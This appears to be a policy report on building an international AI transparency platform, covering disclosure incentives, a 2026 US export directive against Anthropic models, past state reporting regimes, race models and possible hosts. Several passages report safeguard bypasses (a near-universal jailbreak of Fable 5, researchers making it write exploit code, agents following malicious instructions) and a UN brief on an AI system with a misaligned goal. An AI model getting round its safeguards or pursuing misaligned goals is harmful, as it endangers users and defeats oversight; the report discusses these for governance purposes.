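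Companies are less supportive of disclosure when the details could hurt them. In ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), Altman called for "accurate and speedy" incident reporting, but OpenAI had taken weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in. The Frontier Model Forum, to which both companies belong, argued in May that deadlines should allow time for thorough analysis and that near misses generally belong in voluntary channels. Its concerns about vague definitions and too many trivial reports are reasonable, but voluntary channels would let each developer decide whether to disclose its near misses. The Forum published its brief before the summer's break-ins, so its members may have changed their minds.

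Anthropic let METR in and allowed it to publish criticism before any law required either. This is the best evidence that a company will accept disclosure that could hurt it. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has offered to publish its training methods.

Anthropic is less willing to act alone on slowing development. Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own but wants the rest of Amodei's plan to apply across the industry. Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that governments should not accept this kind of reasoning. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quotes him as saying that the race "is the product of choices, choices made by the companies themselves".

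Giving all developers the same disclosure duties would test whether competition is the real obstacle. If every developer had to report its computing power on the same day, none would have to disclose before its rivals. Equal duties work well for test results and incidents, because disclosing these hurts a company largely by making it look worse than a competitor that discloses nothing. They work less well for training methods, because the company with the best method still loses the most when everyone publishes. The public would also have to wait for an agreement on common rules, and the least willing developer could hold out for a weaker duty. Until then, governments could ask companies to disclose whatever they say they would accept disclosing under a common rule.

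Access to markets gives a reluctant company a reason to comply. Anthropic disclosed its computing bills because it wanted to sell shares, and the EU can require reports from Meta under the AI Act even though Meta rejected the Code. But companies can also withhold products from a market. In 2024 Meta kept some of its Llama models out of the EU, blaming the unpredictability of European regulation, and European businesses had to do without them. A small country acting alone would have less leverage than the EU, so it would need partners that imposed the same condition.

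## Which disclosures states would resist

Governments guard information about themselves, such as what their armed forces do with AI. They also guard information that belongs to companies under their jurisdiction, so a company willing to send a report abroad may still need its government's permission. A platform could be useful without most military information, but not without the companies' information.

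### What governments hide about themselves

Governments that demand openness from companies normally exempt their own security services. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU treaties also let a member state withhold information if it thinks disclosure would harm its essential security interests. US federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in their 2024 inventories, but the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to list theirs. States would probably insist on the same exemption from an international platform. The exemption would matter most if a defence ministry trained its own frontier model, because there would be no company to report the model.

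Government computing sites are sensitive because a rival could attack them or cut off their supplies. Chinese entries in the TOP500, a voluntary ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, fell from more than 200 in 2020 to fewer than 70 by late 2024, although China was still building powerful machines. In the meantime, the US government had put several Chinese supercomputing centres on its export blacklist. Fear of further sanctions is the usual explanation for the missing machines, though the Chinese government has not confirmed it. A register of AI data centres could lose entries in the same way if any member used it to choose targets for sanctions.

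Weaknesses that government testers find are harder to exempt from disclosure, because other countries use the same software. When a US agency discovers an unknown software flaw, officials from several agencies decide whether to tell the maker or keep it secret for use in espionage. The National Security Agency said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its review. But the few that an agency keeps can do a lot of damage. The NSA exploited one flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before its tool for doing so leaked in 2017, and hackers then used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

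AI safety institutes have been fairly open about weaknesses in other countries' models, including an ally's. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that agents built on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. Xander Davies, who leads attack testing at Britain's institute, wrote on 9 June 2026 that his colleagues had made "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak" of Fable 5, a new model from the American developer Anthropic, according to The Stack. He described how long the work took and what it achieved, which is roughly what a platform would need. An institute would probably be much less forthcoming about a weakness in a model that its own armed forces relied on.

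### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same day. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon got past some of Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. After the US government heard about their report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it would need a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted by News Times (2026).

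| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | Lutnick's letter arrives at 5.21 pm, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the letter |
| 23 June | A customer with employees in Canada sues the government |
| 26 June | In a second letter, Lutnick exempts listed partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 |
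| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 becomes available again worldwide |

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that Lutnick had given no specific details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. The company later found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to. A person close to Anthropic told the Miami Herald that the company had tested the model with the government before release and received its approval. If so, even a developer whose government had tested and approved its model could not predict what it would be allowed to share.

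The legal argument matters for a platform because it concerns what counts as an export. American law has long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Lutnick went further and treated the use of a model over the internet the same way. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not already have had it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares a Fable user, who receives answers but never sees the model's weights or code, to a cloud computing customer. The department could reply that access is enough to distill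 the model.

If the department's reading is right, an international body would need a licence before its non-American experts could test an American model. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but under the June letter's wording, its British staff would have needed a licence to continue. The same would have applied to a secretariat with employees from 30 countries and to a foreign evaluator working inside Anthropic's offices, since the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees.

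The directive is only indirect evidence of how Washington would treat written reports, because Lutnick restricted access to the models but did not forbid Anthropic from describing them, and the company published its side of the dispute that same evening. But detailed technical information can also count as controlled technology under the export rules, which exempt material that is already public. A developer might be free to put a short system card on its website but need a licence to send a fuller, confidential version to a foreign secretariat. States that want confidential reporting would have to obtain a general licence for it in advance.

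Outsiders might also never learn that a government had blocked a report. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the department sends confidentially to a single company, and it became public only because Bloomberg obtained a copy. Where the law allows, a platform could let developers mark an item as withheld on a government's orders without giving the reason.

Foreign organisations got Mythos 5 back more slowly than American ones. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick attached a list of approved organisations to his second letter and kept the controls for everyone else. Around the same time, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, DW reported. Bove (2026) quotes Lutnick's explanation that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

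The dispute left the US government with better information. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised designated US agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and its threat reports before publication. It made no matching promise to any other government. Anthropic hoped the arrangement could become a template for global coordination, but other countries would first need a way to receive the same information.

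Allied governments reacted mostly to the loss of access. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Politicians in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called access to frontier AI "critical infrastructure", according to Tom's Hardware. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* suggested that the order might be an early sign of governments treating AI development as a security matter. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mainly criticised the volatility. It would be easier to design a platform around a predictable restriction, because the platform could at least tell its members which items to expect.

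China also restricts what its companies can disclose, through a standing rule. Since September 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. Nobody may share details of an undisclosed flaw with a foreign organisation or person other than the product's maker. Two months later, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software that runs on a vast number of servers, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The rule allowed this, but the ministry suspended its information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too. A Chinese developer that wanted to warn an international secretariat about an unfixed weakness in someone else's AI model would probably need official approval.

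### What governments have asked for

**The United States** objects mainly to international control of AI, rather than to all international information-sharing. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that "we totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. He argued that progress depends on sovereign nations rather than bureaucratic management. The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, also objected that international bodies had promoted burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape technical standards for surveillance.

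American diplomats have applied this position even to a body with no regulatory powers. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the US representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Yet the day before Kratsios spoke, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he wanted an "AI verification system that everyone can trust" to help enforce the ban on biological weapons. His government also agreed to exchange incident reports with China. Washington therefore seems most likely to accept a narrow arrangement that it helped design and that lets it decide item by item what to share.

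**China** has supported an international institution since October 2023, when its government published the Global AI Governance Initiative. The initiative backs UN discussions on creating a body to govern AI. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and the use of technological monopolies and unilateral sanctions to disrupt supply chains. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be headquartered in Shanghai. He argued that rules were fragmented and that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

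Li's proposal emphasised cooperation and access to technology more than disclosure by developers. The action plan China published alongside it supports sharing information about AI safety threats, but the software-flaw rule shows that Beijing wants to receive such information first and decide who else gets it. Chinese officials also have an economic reason to prefer an organisation that shares technology, because American export controls limit the chips their companies can buy. They would presumably resist a register that gave the exact size and location of Chinese computing clusters, since US officials could use it to enforce those controls.

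**The European Union** already requires confidential reports from frontier developers, including foreign ones, so it would have to give up less than either of the two leading countries. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, responded to the June directive by calling powerful AI models "a shared global challenge" and Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026)). She also wanted to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology. These aims could conflict, because if Europe builds its own frontier models, its governments will have more secrets to protect, and the EU treaties already let them keep such secrets.

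States without frontier developers mainly want to receive information. The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI reported in September 2024 that, of seven prominent international AI initiatives outside the UN, seven wealthy countries took part in all and 118 countries took part in none. In July 2025 the BRICS group, whose members include Brazil, Ethiopia, India and Indonesia as well as China and Russia, called for UN-centred governance that meets the needs of all countries, including poorer ones. The call that Norway and Finland launched in September 2026 also asked for scientific capacity in every region.

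These countries would also have information they want to keep private. A government that reports an AI intrusion may reveal that its systems are badly protected, and one that describes how its police use AI may face protests at home. For countries that host American data centres, a reporting duty could conflict with a promise to the US government. All these countries may still strongly support disclosure, because most of the burden would fall on others.

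### How states have behaved under earlier schemes

Governments have often promised to report sensitive information to one another, but how well they have kept those promises varies a lot. The figures below are approximate, and those for the health regulations count routine yearly reports rather than outbreak notices.

| Scheme | Who must report | Early participation | Later participation |
|---|---|---|---|
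| Biological Weapons Convention returns | Every member, by political agreement | Fewer than 20 states in 1987 | About 70 of 165 members in 2012; just over half of about 185 in the early 2020s |
| UN Register of Conventional Arms | Nobody: reports are voluntary | More than 90 states for 1992 | About 125 for 2001; roughly 40 to 70 in most years since the mid-2010s |
| International Health Regulations, yearly self-assessment | Every party, by law | 128 of 194 answered a questionnaire in 2010 | More than 180 of 196 in the early 2020s |

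The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to send each other yearly reports on high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks, and in 1991 they added biodefence research and past weapons programmes. Participation has grown slowly for nearly 40 years. Some governments lack the staff to prepare the reports, and others see little benefit because nobody checks them and many are not public.

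The Soviet Union was among the first states to file declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention, but it left out the biological weapons programme it was secretly running, then the largest in the world. Russia did not acknowledge the programme in its declarations until 1992. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would put national security and confidential business information at risk while doing little to catch cheats. States would probably raise the same objections to a proposal to inspect AI developers.

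The UN arms register had a much faster start. Since 1992 it has asked governments to report their imports and exports of seven kinds of major weapons, such as tanks, warships and combat aircraft. Participation peaked around 2001 and then fell by more than half. Much of the fall came from countries that had nothing to report and stopped sending forms to say so. Because the largest exporters mostly kept reporting, the UN has estimated that the register covers over 90 per cent of the trade.

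The register also provides a partial check, because buyers and sellers both report each sale. If Germany reports selling ten tanks to Chile, Chile should report buying ten tanks from Germany, and the sale is still on record if Chile reports nothing. A platform could match chipmakers' sales with data centres' purchases in the same way. But a political dispute can still stop a state from reporting for years. China stopped in the late 1990s because the United States had listed US arms sales to Taiwan, which China regards as its own territory, and did not resume until 2007. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so the same dispute could easily arise over a chip register.

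Under the International Health Regulations, which took effect in their current form in 2007, a government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing that an outbreak may threaten other countries. The WHO can also act on news reports, messages from doctors and other unofficial sources, and ask the government to confirm them. Most early signals reach the WHO through such sources. The typical delay between the start of an outbreak and the first public report fell from about 40 days in 1996 to 19 in 2009, according to research led by Emily Chan. Part of that improvement came before the 2007 rules and probably owes more to the internet.

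On 31 December 2019, at the start of the COVID-19 outbreak, the WHO's office in China found a notice about unexplained pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health commission. The WHO asked the Chinese government for information the next day and received a reply on 3 January. It could request information without waiting for a formal notification, but it could not send investigators into Wuhan without permission.

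Governments also see that reporting a problem quickly can bring restrictions. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. South African officials complained that the world was punishing them for good science. Similarly, if a country reported a dangerous AI model, other countries could block its companies' products. Members of a platform might therefore agree beforehand not to restrict a product solely because its home country reported a problem promptly, unless the danger is continuing.

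The number of participating countries is by itself a poor measure of a scheme's usefulness. The arms register stayed useful with fewer than half of the world's states reporting, because the main exporters were among them. More countries began submitting biological weapons returns over time, but the returns did little to expose the most serious violation. For frontier AI, reports from the United States and China would matter more than reports from 100 countries without developers. Those countries could still contribute as the WHO's unofficial sources do, by telling a secretariat what they see in their own networks.

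### Does knowing a rival's progress make a race safer?

States also have a reason to withhold information about how capable their models are, because it could change how hard their rivals compete. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, makes the best-known argument that such information can be dangerous. It models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.

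Each team has a capability, set at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so taking more care slows it down. The team with the highest score wins, however small its lead. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

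A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI. The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number of teams is n. Armstrong and colleagues worked out how much safety each team would choose if it had no reason to change its mind given what the others were doing:

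- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses µ/(en).
- If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses x/(en − e + 1).
- If everyone knows every team's capability, the leading team chooses its lead over the second team divided by e.

Safety cannot exceed 1, so any larger result means full safety.

Take two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2. If they know nothing, each chooses full safety and has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A team that cut its safety to 0.99 would raise its chance of winning to about 50.5 per cent, but its AI would work only 99 per cent of the time. Its chance of building a working AI would be 0.505 × 0.99, slightly less than 50 per cent, so the cut is not worth it.

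Now suppose that team A's capability is 1.2 and team B's is 0.8, and that both know these numbers. If A chooses a safety level of 0.5, it scores 0.7. B can beat that by cutting its own safety to just under 0.1. B's AI would then very probably cause a disaster, but B values A's victory at zero, so even a small chance of success is better than losing. A can stop B only by cutting its own safety to 0.4, which raises A's score to 0.8. B could then match A only by taking no precautions, which would make disaster certain and gain B nothing. A therefore wins, with a 60 per cent risk of disaster.

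If each team knew only its own capability, A would choose a safety level of 0.6, and the risk would be 40 per cent. But if A had a capability of 1.8 and B had 0.3, knowing both numbers would reduce the risk, because A could choose full safety and still score 0.8, which B could not reach.

| Capabilities of A and B | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
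| 1.2 and 0.8 | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| 1.8 and 0.3 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In practice, developers know a good deal about their own models, so the first column is unrealistic and a platform must choose between the other two. With two teams and µ = 2, publishing capabilities raises the average risk from 33 to 42 per cent. Publishing lowers the risk when the leader is far ahead and raises it when the teams are close, and close races are common enough in this case that the increase outweighs the reduction.

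Whether publishing capabilities makes the race safer depends on the model's parameters. If enmity falls to 0.5 and everything else stays the same, the risk is 19 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 23 per cent when everyone knows both teams' capabilities. If µ also falls to 0.5, so that cutting corners matters much more than skill, the risk is 78 per cent with private capabilities and 67 per cent with public ones, so publishing them makes the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can hinder the trust teams need to reach an agreement.

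### Why a later model reached a different answer

The teams in the worked example are quick to cut corners because the smallest lead wins the whole race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead varies the value of a small lead, in a model of states competing over a dangerous military technology. The more "decisive" the race, the more a slightly better performance raises a state's chance of victory. In the model, more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

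Suppose, for example, that two equally capable states both choose a safety level of 0.9, and each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, so its chance of ending up with a working technology is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45 per cent. One state considers cutting its safety level to 0.8. If any lead guarantees victory, the cut raises its chance of success to 80 per cent, so it makes the cut. If the lead raises its chance of winning only to 55 per cent, its chance of success falls to 0.55 × 0.8, or 44 per cent, so it stays at 0.9.

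As in the earlier model, states compete less when they learn that the gap with a rival is wide, and more when they learn that it is narrow. But the second effect is weaker when a small lead is worth less. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, a 2023 paper on the price of computing power, summarises the overall result that publishing capabilities reduces risk unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners on safety can almost guarantee victory. The worked example above falls within that exception because its teams have the maximum enmity and any lead wins. The two models are therefore more consistent than their conclusions suggest.

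It is uncertain which assumption fits frontier AI better. Leading developers have repeatedly overtaken one another, so a lead of a few weeks has not yet decided the race. Such a lead could matter much more if AI systems took over most AI research, because a developer slightly ahead might then pull away from the others. Governments that expect this will be more reluctant to reveal how capable their companies' models are, and the early race model gives them some grounds for that reluctance.

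Neither model lets rivals respond to each other over many months. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that continually decide how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. Both firms are exposed to disaster once the more capable one gets ahead of what safety research can handle. They can keep to a safe pace under some conditions, but this is harder if each can hide its internal models for a fixed time before release, probably because a firm that secretly speeds up keeps its advantage until the other finds out.

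*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had volunteers play a game in which they chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. They took fewer unsafe steps when the risk to themselves was high, but some continued because competitors were doing the same. The paper recommends transparency and monitoring to reduce the pressure to match unsafe behaviour. However, if falling behind drives unsafe development, as the title says, a platform that shows a state how far behind it is could encourage the behaviour the researchers want to prevent. The experiment is also weak evidence of what a government would do, because the participants were volunteers in a game.

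### Disclosing safety practice or capability

None of the three models treats a safety report as a separate kind of disclosure, but its effect can be inferred. If team A, with a capability of 1.2, and team B, with 0.8, could each verify that the other had chosen full safety, A would still win. At maximum enmity, the risk of disaster would fall from 60 per cent to zero, but B would gain nothing from the agreement. If enmity were 0.5, A would choose a safety level of 0.8 without an agreement, and full safety on both sides would raise B's expected payoff from 0.4 to 0.5. B would then have a reason to sign even though it would lose, provided that someone could check what A does.

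| Model | Disclosing capability | Disclosing safety practice |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Raises risk when enmity is high; can lower it when enmity is low and cutting corners matters more than skill | Helps if verification lets teams agree on more safety |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Lowers risk unless the race is very rivalrous and cutting corners nearly guarantees victory | Helps for the same reason |
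| Fudenberg and Koh | Makes a safe pace easier to sustain, especially if it covers internal models | Helps if shared methods speed up safety research, which also favours a safe pace |

All three models support verified disclosure of safety practices, while the case for disclosing capabilities depends on how hostile the rivals are and how much a small lead is worth. A platform could start by asking developers to disclose which tests they run, who can stop a training run and whether an outsider has checked the safeguards. Governments could exchange information about capabilities more selectively, for instance by confirming that an AI model has crossed an agreed danger threshold without revealing its exact score.

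The two kinds of information are not always separable. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that safety research can also make models more capable, and that cooperation can expose sensitive information about strategic technology. If a developer reports that its safeguards stopped a model from breaking into a power company's network, it also tells its rivals that the model could probably have broken in otherwise. A state that accepted reports on safety practice would still want to review some of them before they were sent abroad.

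## Who could run the platform

The choice of host affects how much information a platform would receive, because governments control what their companies send abroad partly out of concern about who will read it. Five kinds of host are plausible: the OECD, a body within the United Nations, the international network of AI safety institutes, a new agency modelled on the IAEA, and a federation in which national authorities keep the reports and exchange only the parts they have agreed to share.

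| Test | OECD | UN body | Institute network | New agency | Federation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the United States and China belong? | Only the United States | Both, but Washington opposes a UN role | Only the United States | Both would have to agree to join | Each could join for selected items |
| Technical staff | Mostly policy analysts | 40 outside experts and a small secretariat | The strongest, especially in Britain | None yet | Varies by country |
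| Ability to keep secrets | Good record with tax data, untried with AI | No procedure in the current mandate | Members keep their own secrets | Whatever the treaty provides | Most secrets stay at home |
| Legal power over developers | None | None | None as a network | Whatever the treaty provides | National law, where it exists |
| Speed | About a year for a new scheme | Next review of the mandate from late 2027 | Could start now | Probably several years | Fast between willing countries |
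| Legitimacy among other states | Limited | The strongest | Limited | Strong if poorer countries benefit | Weak for countries left out |

The OECD already collects reports from frontier developers, although only public ones. It has 38 member countries and normally decides by consensus, so the US government could block an expansion of this reporting. China and most developing countries would have no vote. But the OECD does have experience with confidential information, because tax authorities around the world use its encrypted system to exchange data about companies and bank accounts.

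### What the UN has already created

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025, but neither can require companies to report anything. Its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives one of the two, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The panel writes one summary report a year by "synthesizing and analysing existing research", and can add short briefs on particular subjects. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can explain why a test matters but cannot tell governments to require it.

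The panel covers only civilian AI. It may consult outside experts informally and brief the Assembly up to twice a year. The Assembly did not give it the right to demand documents or test models, and set no rules for storing companies' secrets.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. Participants compare policies, and two co-chairs write a summary. The United Nations' *FAQ* confirms that neither the panel nor the Dialogue regulates or enforces anything. The UN also calls the panel an "early-warning system", which overstates its role somewhat, since it works mainly from other people's research.

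The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, covering seven areas from AI science to child safety (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). Co-chair Maria Ressa said that members included a finding only if it had broad scientific consensus (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). This makes the report harder to dismiss, but it also makes the panel slower to warn. The panel itself noted that by the time evidence is clear, it may be too late to act.

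Most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, according to a UN report summarized by Reuters (The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*). A platform that only forwarded technical reports to 193 governments would therefore help few of them. The host would need staff who could explain what those reports meant for a country's hospitals or banks. The UN panel also wanted stronger independent evaluation and common standards (Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*).

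The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), on 21 September. Examining the Hugging Face attack, the panel concluded that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present together in a real system. It warned that a local failure could spread across national borders. The brief's count of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages, reported in dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, matches figures METR had published in August.

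The panel produced an independent account less than ten weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which is quick for the UN. Other governments could use the account to decide policy, but it came far too late for anyone who needed to close a security hole. The panel also depended on OpenAI's decision to let outside investigators in.

The next UN meeting on the subject is the Assembly's informal plenary on responsible AI on 15 December 2026. Members can exchange views at such a meeting but do not adopt resolutions. At an earlier one, the Assembly's president opened a briefing by the panel's co-chairs, according to a United Nations transcript. The panel plans a fuller report in 2027. The next Dialogue will take place in New York alongside a UN forum on science and technology, in May 2027 if the forum keeps to its usual month.

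The 2027 Dialogue matters more than the first because its co-chairs must also consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's digital agreement, during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The Assembly may then decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue in their present form. The review is the most obvious chance to give a UN body a role in reporting, although the Assembly could pass a separate resolution at any time.

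Money and politics would be obstacles. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources", plus voluntary donations. The secretariat draws on the UN's digital technology office, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, none of which runs a laboratory for testing frontier models. An American delegate told the Assembly that "we will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, according to the Inquirer. The Security Council can impose duties on every state, but the United States and China each have a veto there.

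The IAEA shows that a body in the UN family can keep secrets. A UN platform would need a separate staff like the IAEA's, with its own legal duties of confidentiality. The scientific panel should probably not do this work. Its members have other jobs, and its reports carry weight partly because the panel has no deals with companies to protect.

### The network of AI safety institutes

The national institutes have the technical staff that the UN lacks. They launched their network in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the statement that led to the network but were not among the founders. China presented its own counterpart to the institutes in early 2025, outside the network. In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International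 Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The members have held several joint testing exercises. In the first, institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could change the results. In the second, members tested two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, to see whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. In a third, held in 2025, members tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks.

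This is useful preparation for a platform, which would need test results that are comparable across countries. But the first two exercises used models whose weights anyone could download, so they provide little evidence of whether the members could protect a developer's secrets together. The network also has no treaty, and its members' access to unreleased models depends mostly on voluntary agreements with companies.

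Funding is very uneven. Britain's AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year, about six times the $15 million that Lee and Hedlin reported for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the centre's predecessor in 2024. The IAEA, by comparison, spends around €160 million a year on nuclear verification.

A platform run by the network would therefore rely heavily on Britain for expertise and on the United States for access to companies. If the US government withdrew, the British institute would still have its engineers, but they could lose access to much of what they work on.

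### Designs for a new institution

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, grouped the tasks of international AI governance into four models:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert consensus about opportunities and risks, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance.
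- A Frontier AI Collaborative would bring governments and companies together to widen access to AI, much as the partnership Gavi does with vaccines.
- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computing power and models they need for joint safety research, on the pattern of the physics laboratory CERN.

The UN's scientific panel closely resembles the proposed Commission. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the paper, now co-chairs the panel. A transparency platform would fit best in the Governance Organization, because somebody has to set a reporting standard before anyone can compare reports.

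Ho and colleagues describe several levels of monitoring. Countries can report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. An organisation can check whether each country has good rules and enforces them. At the most intrusive level, inspectors visit data centres. Ho and colleagues expect more intrusive monitoring to be harder to agree on, which is a reason to start a platform with self-reporting and add checks later.

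They also identify a difficult choice about membership. A small group of countries with frontier developers can act quickly on an urgent risk, but if it writes the rules alone, it may struggle to recruit other countries afterwards. One compromise for a platform could be to let a small group handle technical warnings while all members vote on reporting rules and budgets.

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would develop safety standards, monitor compliance, and spread access to AI's benefits. He takes this combination from the IAEA, which both promotes and inspects peaceful nuclear energy. Poorer countries would have more reason to join an agency that offered them training and computing power than one that only inspected other people's data centres.

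He would build the agency in five phases. National institutes would first test new frontier models, then set up ways to share data and test together. Governments would use international AI summits to turn the results into common safeguards, perhaps with a permanent secretariat to provide continuity between hosts. The agency would begin monitoring in the fourth phase and try out inspections in the fifth.

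Monitoring could start simply, by checking whether companies have published the documents they promised and comparing those documents with the findings of national institutes. This would not require a treaty. On-site inspections would take much longer to set up. Governments agreed on the IAEA's model for full safeguards only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after they founded the agency.

Belfield thinks an agency of US allies is more likely than one that includes China. He cites the general rivalry between the United States and China, Chinese anger over American chip controls, and Western fears of espionage. Such an agency would cover most of today's leading developers if the United States joined. But it would leave out China, whose progress worries American officials most, so they might refuse to bind their own companies.

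The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts from the opposite assumption, with the United States and China as the founding members. Its final aim, a ban on large training runs, goes far beyond transparency, but the early stages of one possible path towards it look a lot like a platform:

1. The two governments issue a joint declaration, begin tracking AI hardware and research, and make limited declarations of what they find.
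2. They open secure channels between senior officials and exchange confidential disclosures every year about their most consequential AI systems. These cover each system's purpose and capabilities, the hardware it runs on, and the location and capacity of data centres, but exclude model weights and algorithms. Each side also gives advance notice of training runs and deployments above agreed thresholds.
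3. They negotiate binding limits and test ways to verify them. Only then do they put the full treaty into effect.

Other countries could join during the second stage by volunteering simpler facts, such as how many data centres and large models they have above a threshold. Scher and colleagues call the sequence a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 could be a small step in that direction, though it covers far less than the yearly disclosures would.

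This design reflects where frontier AI is developed, but it would give other countries little control. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, could amend the treaty only by consensus, so either country could block a change. Other countries, such as Kenya, could propose amendments, which the council would have to consider but could reject.

Any platform could borrow one rule from the full treaty. A government that receives a complaint about its compliance must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.

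### Certifying countries instead of companies

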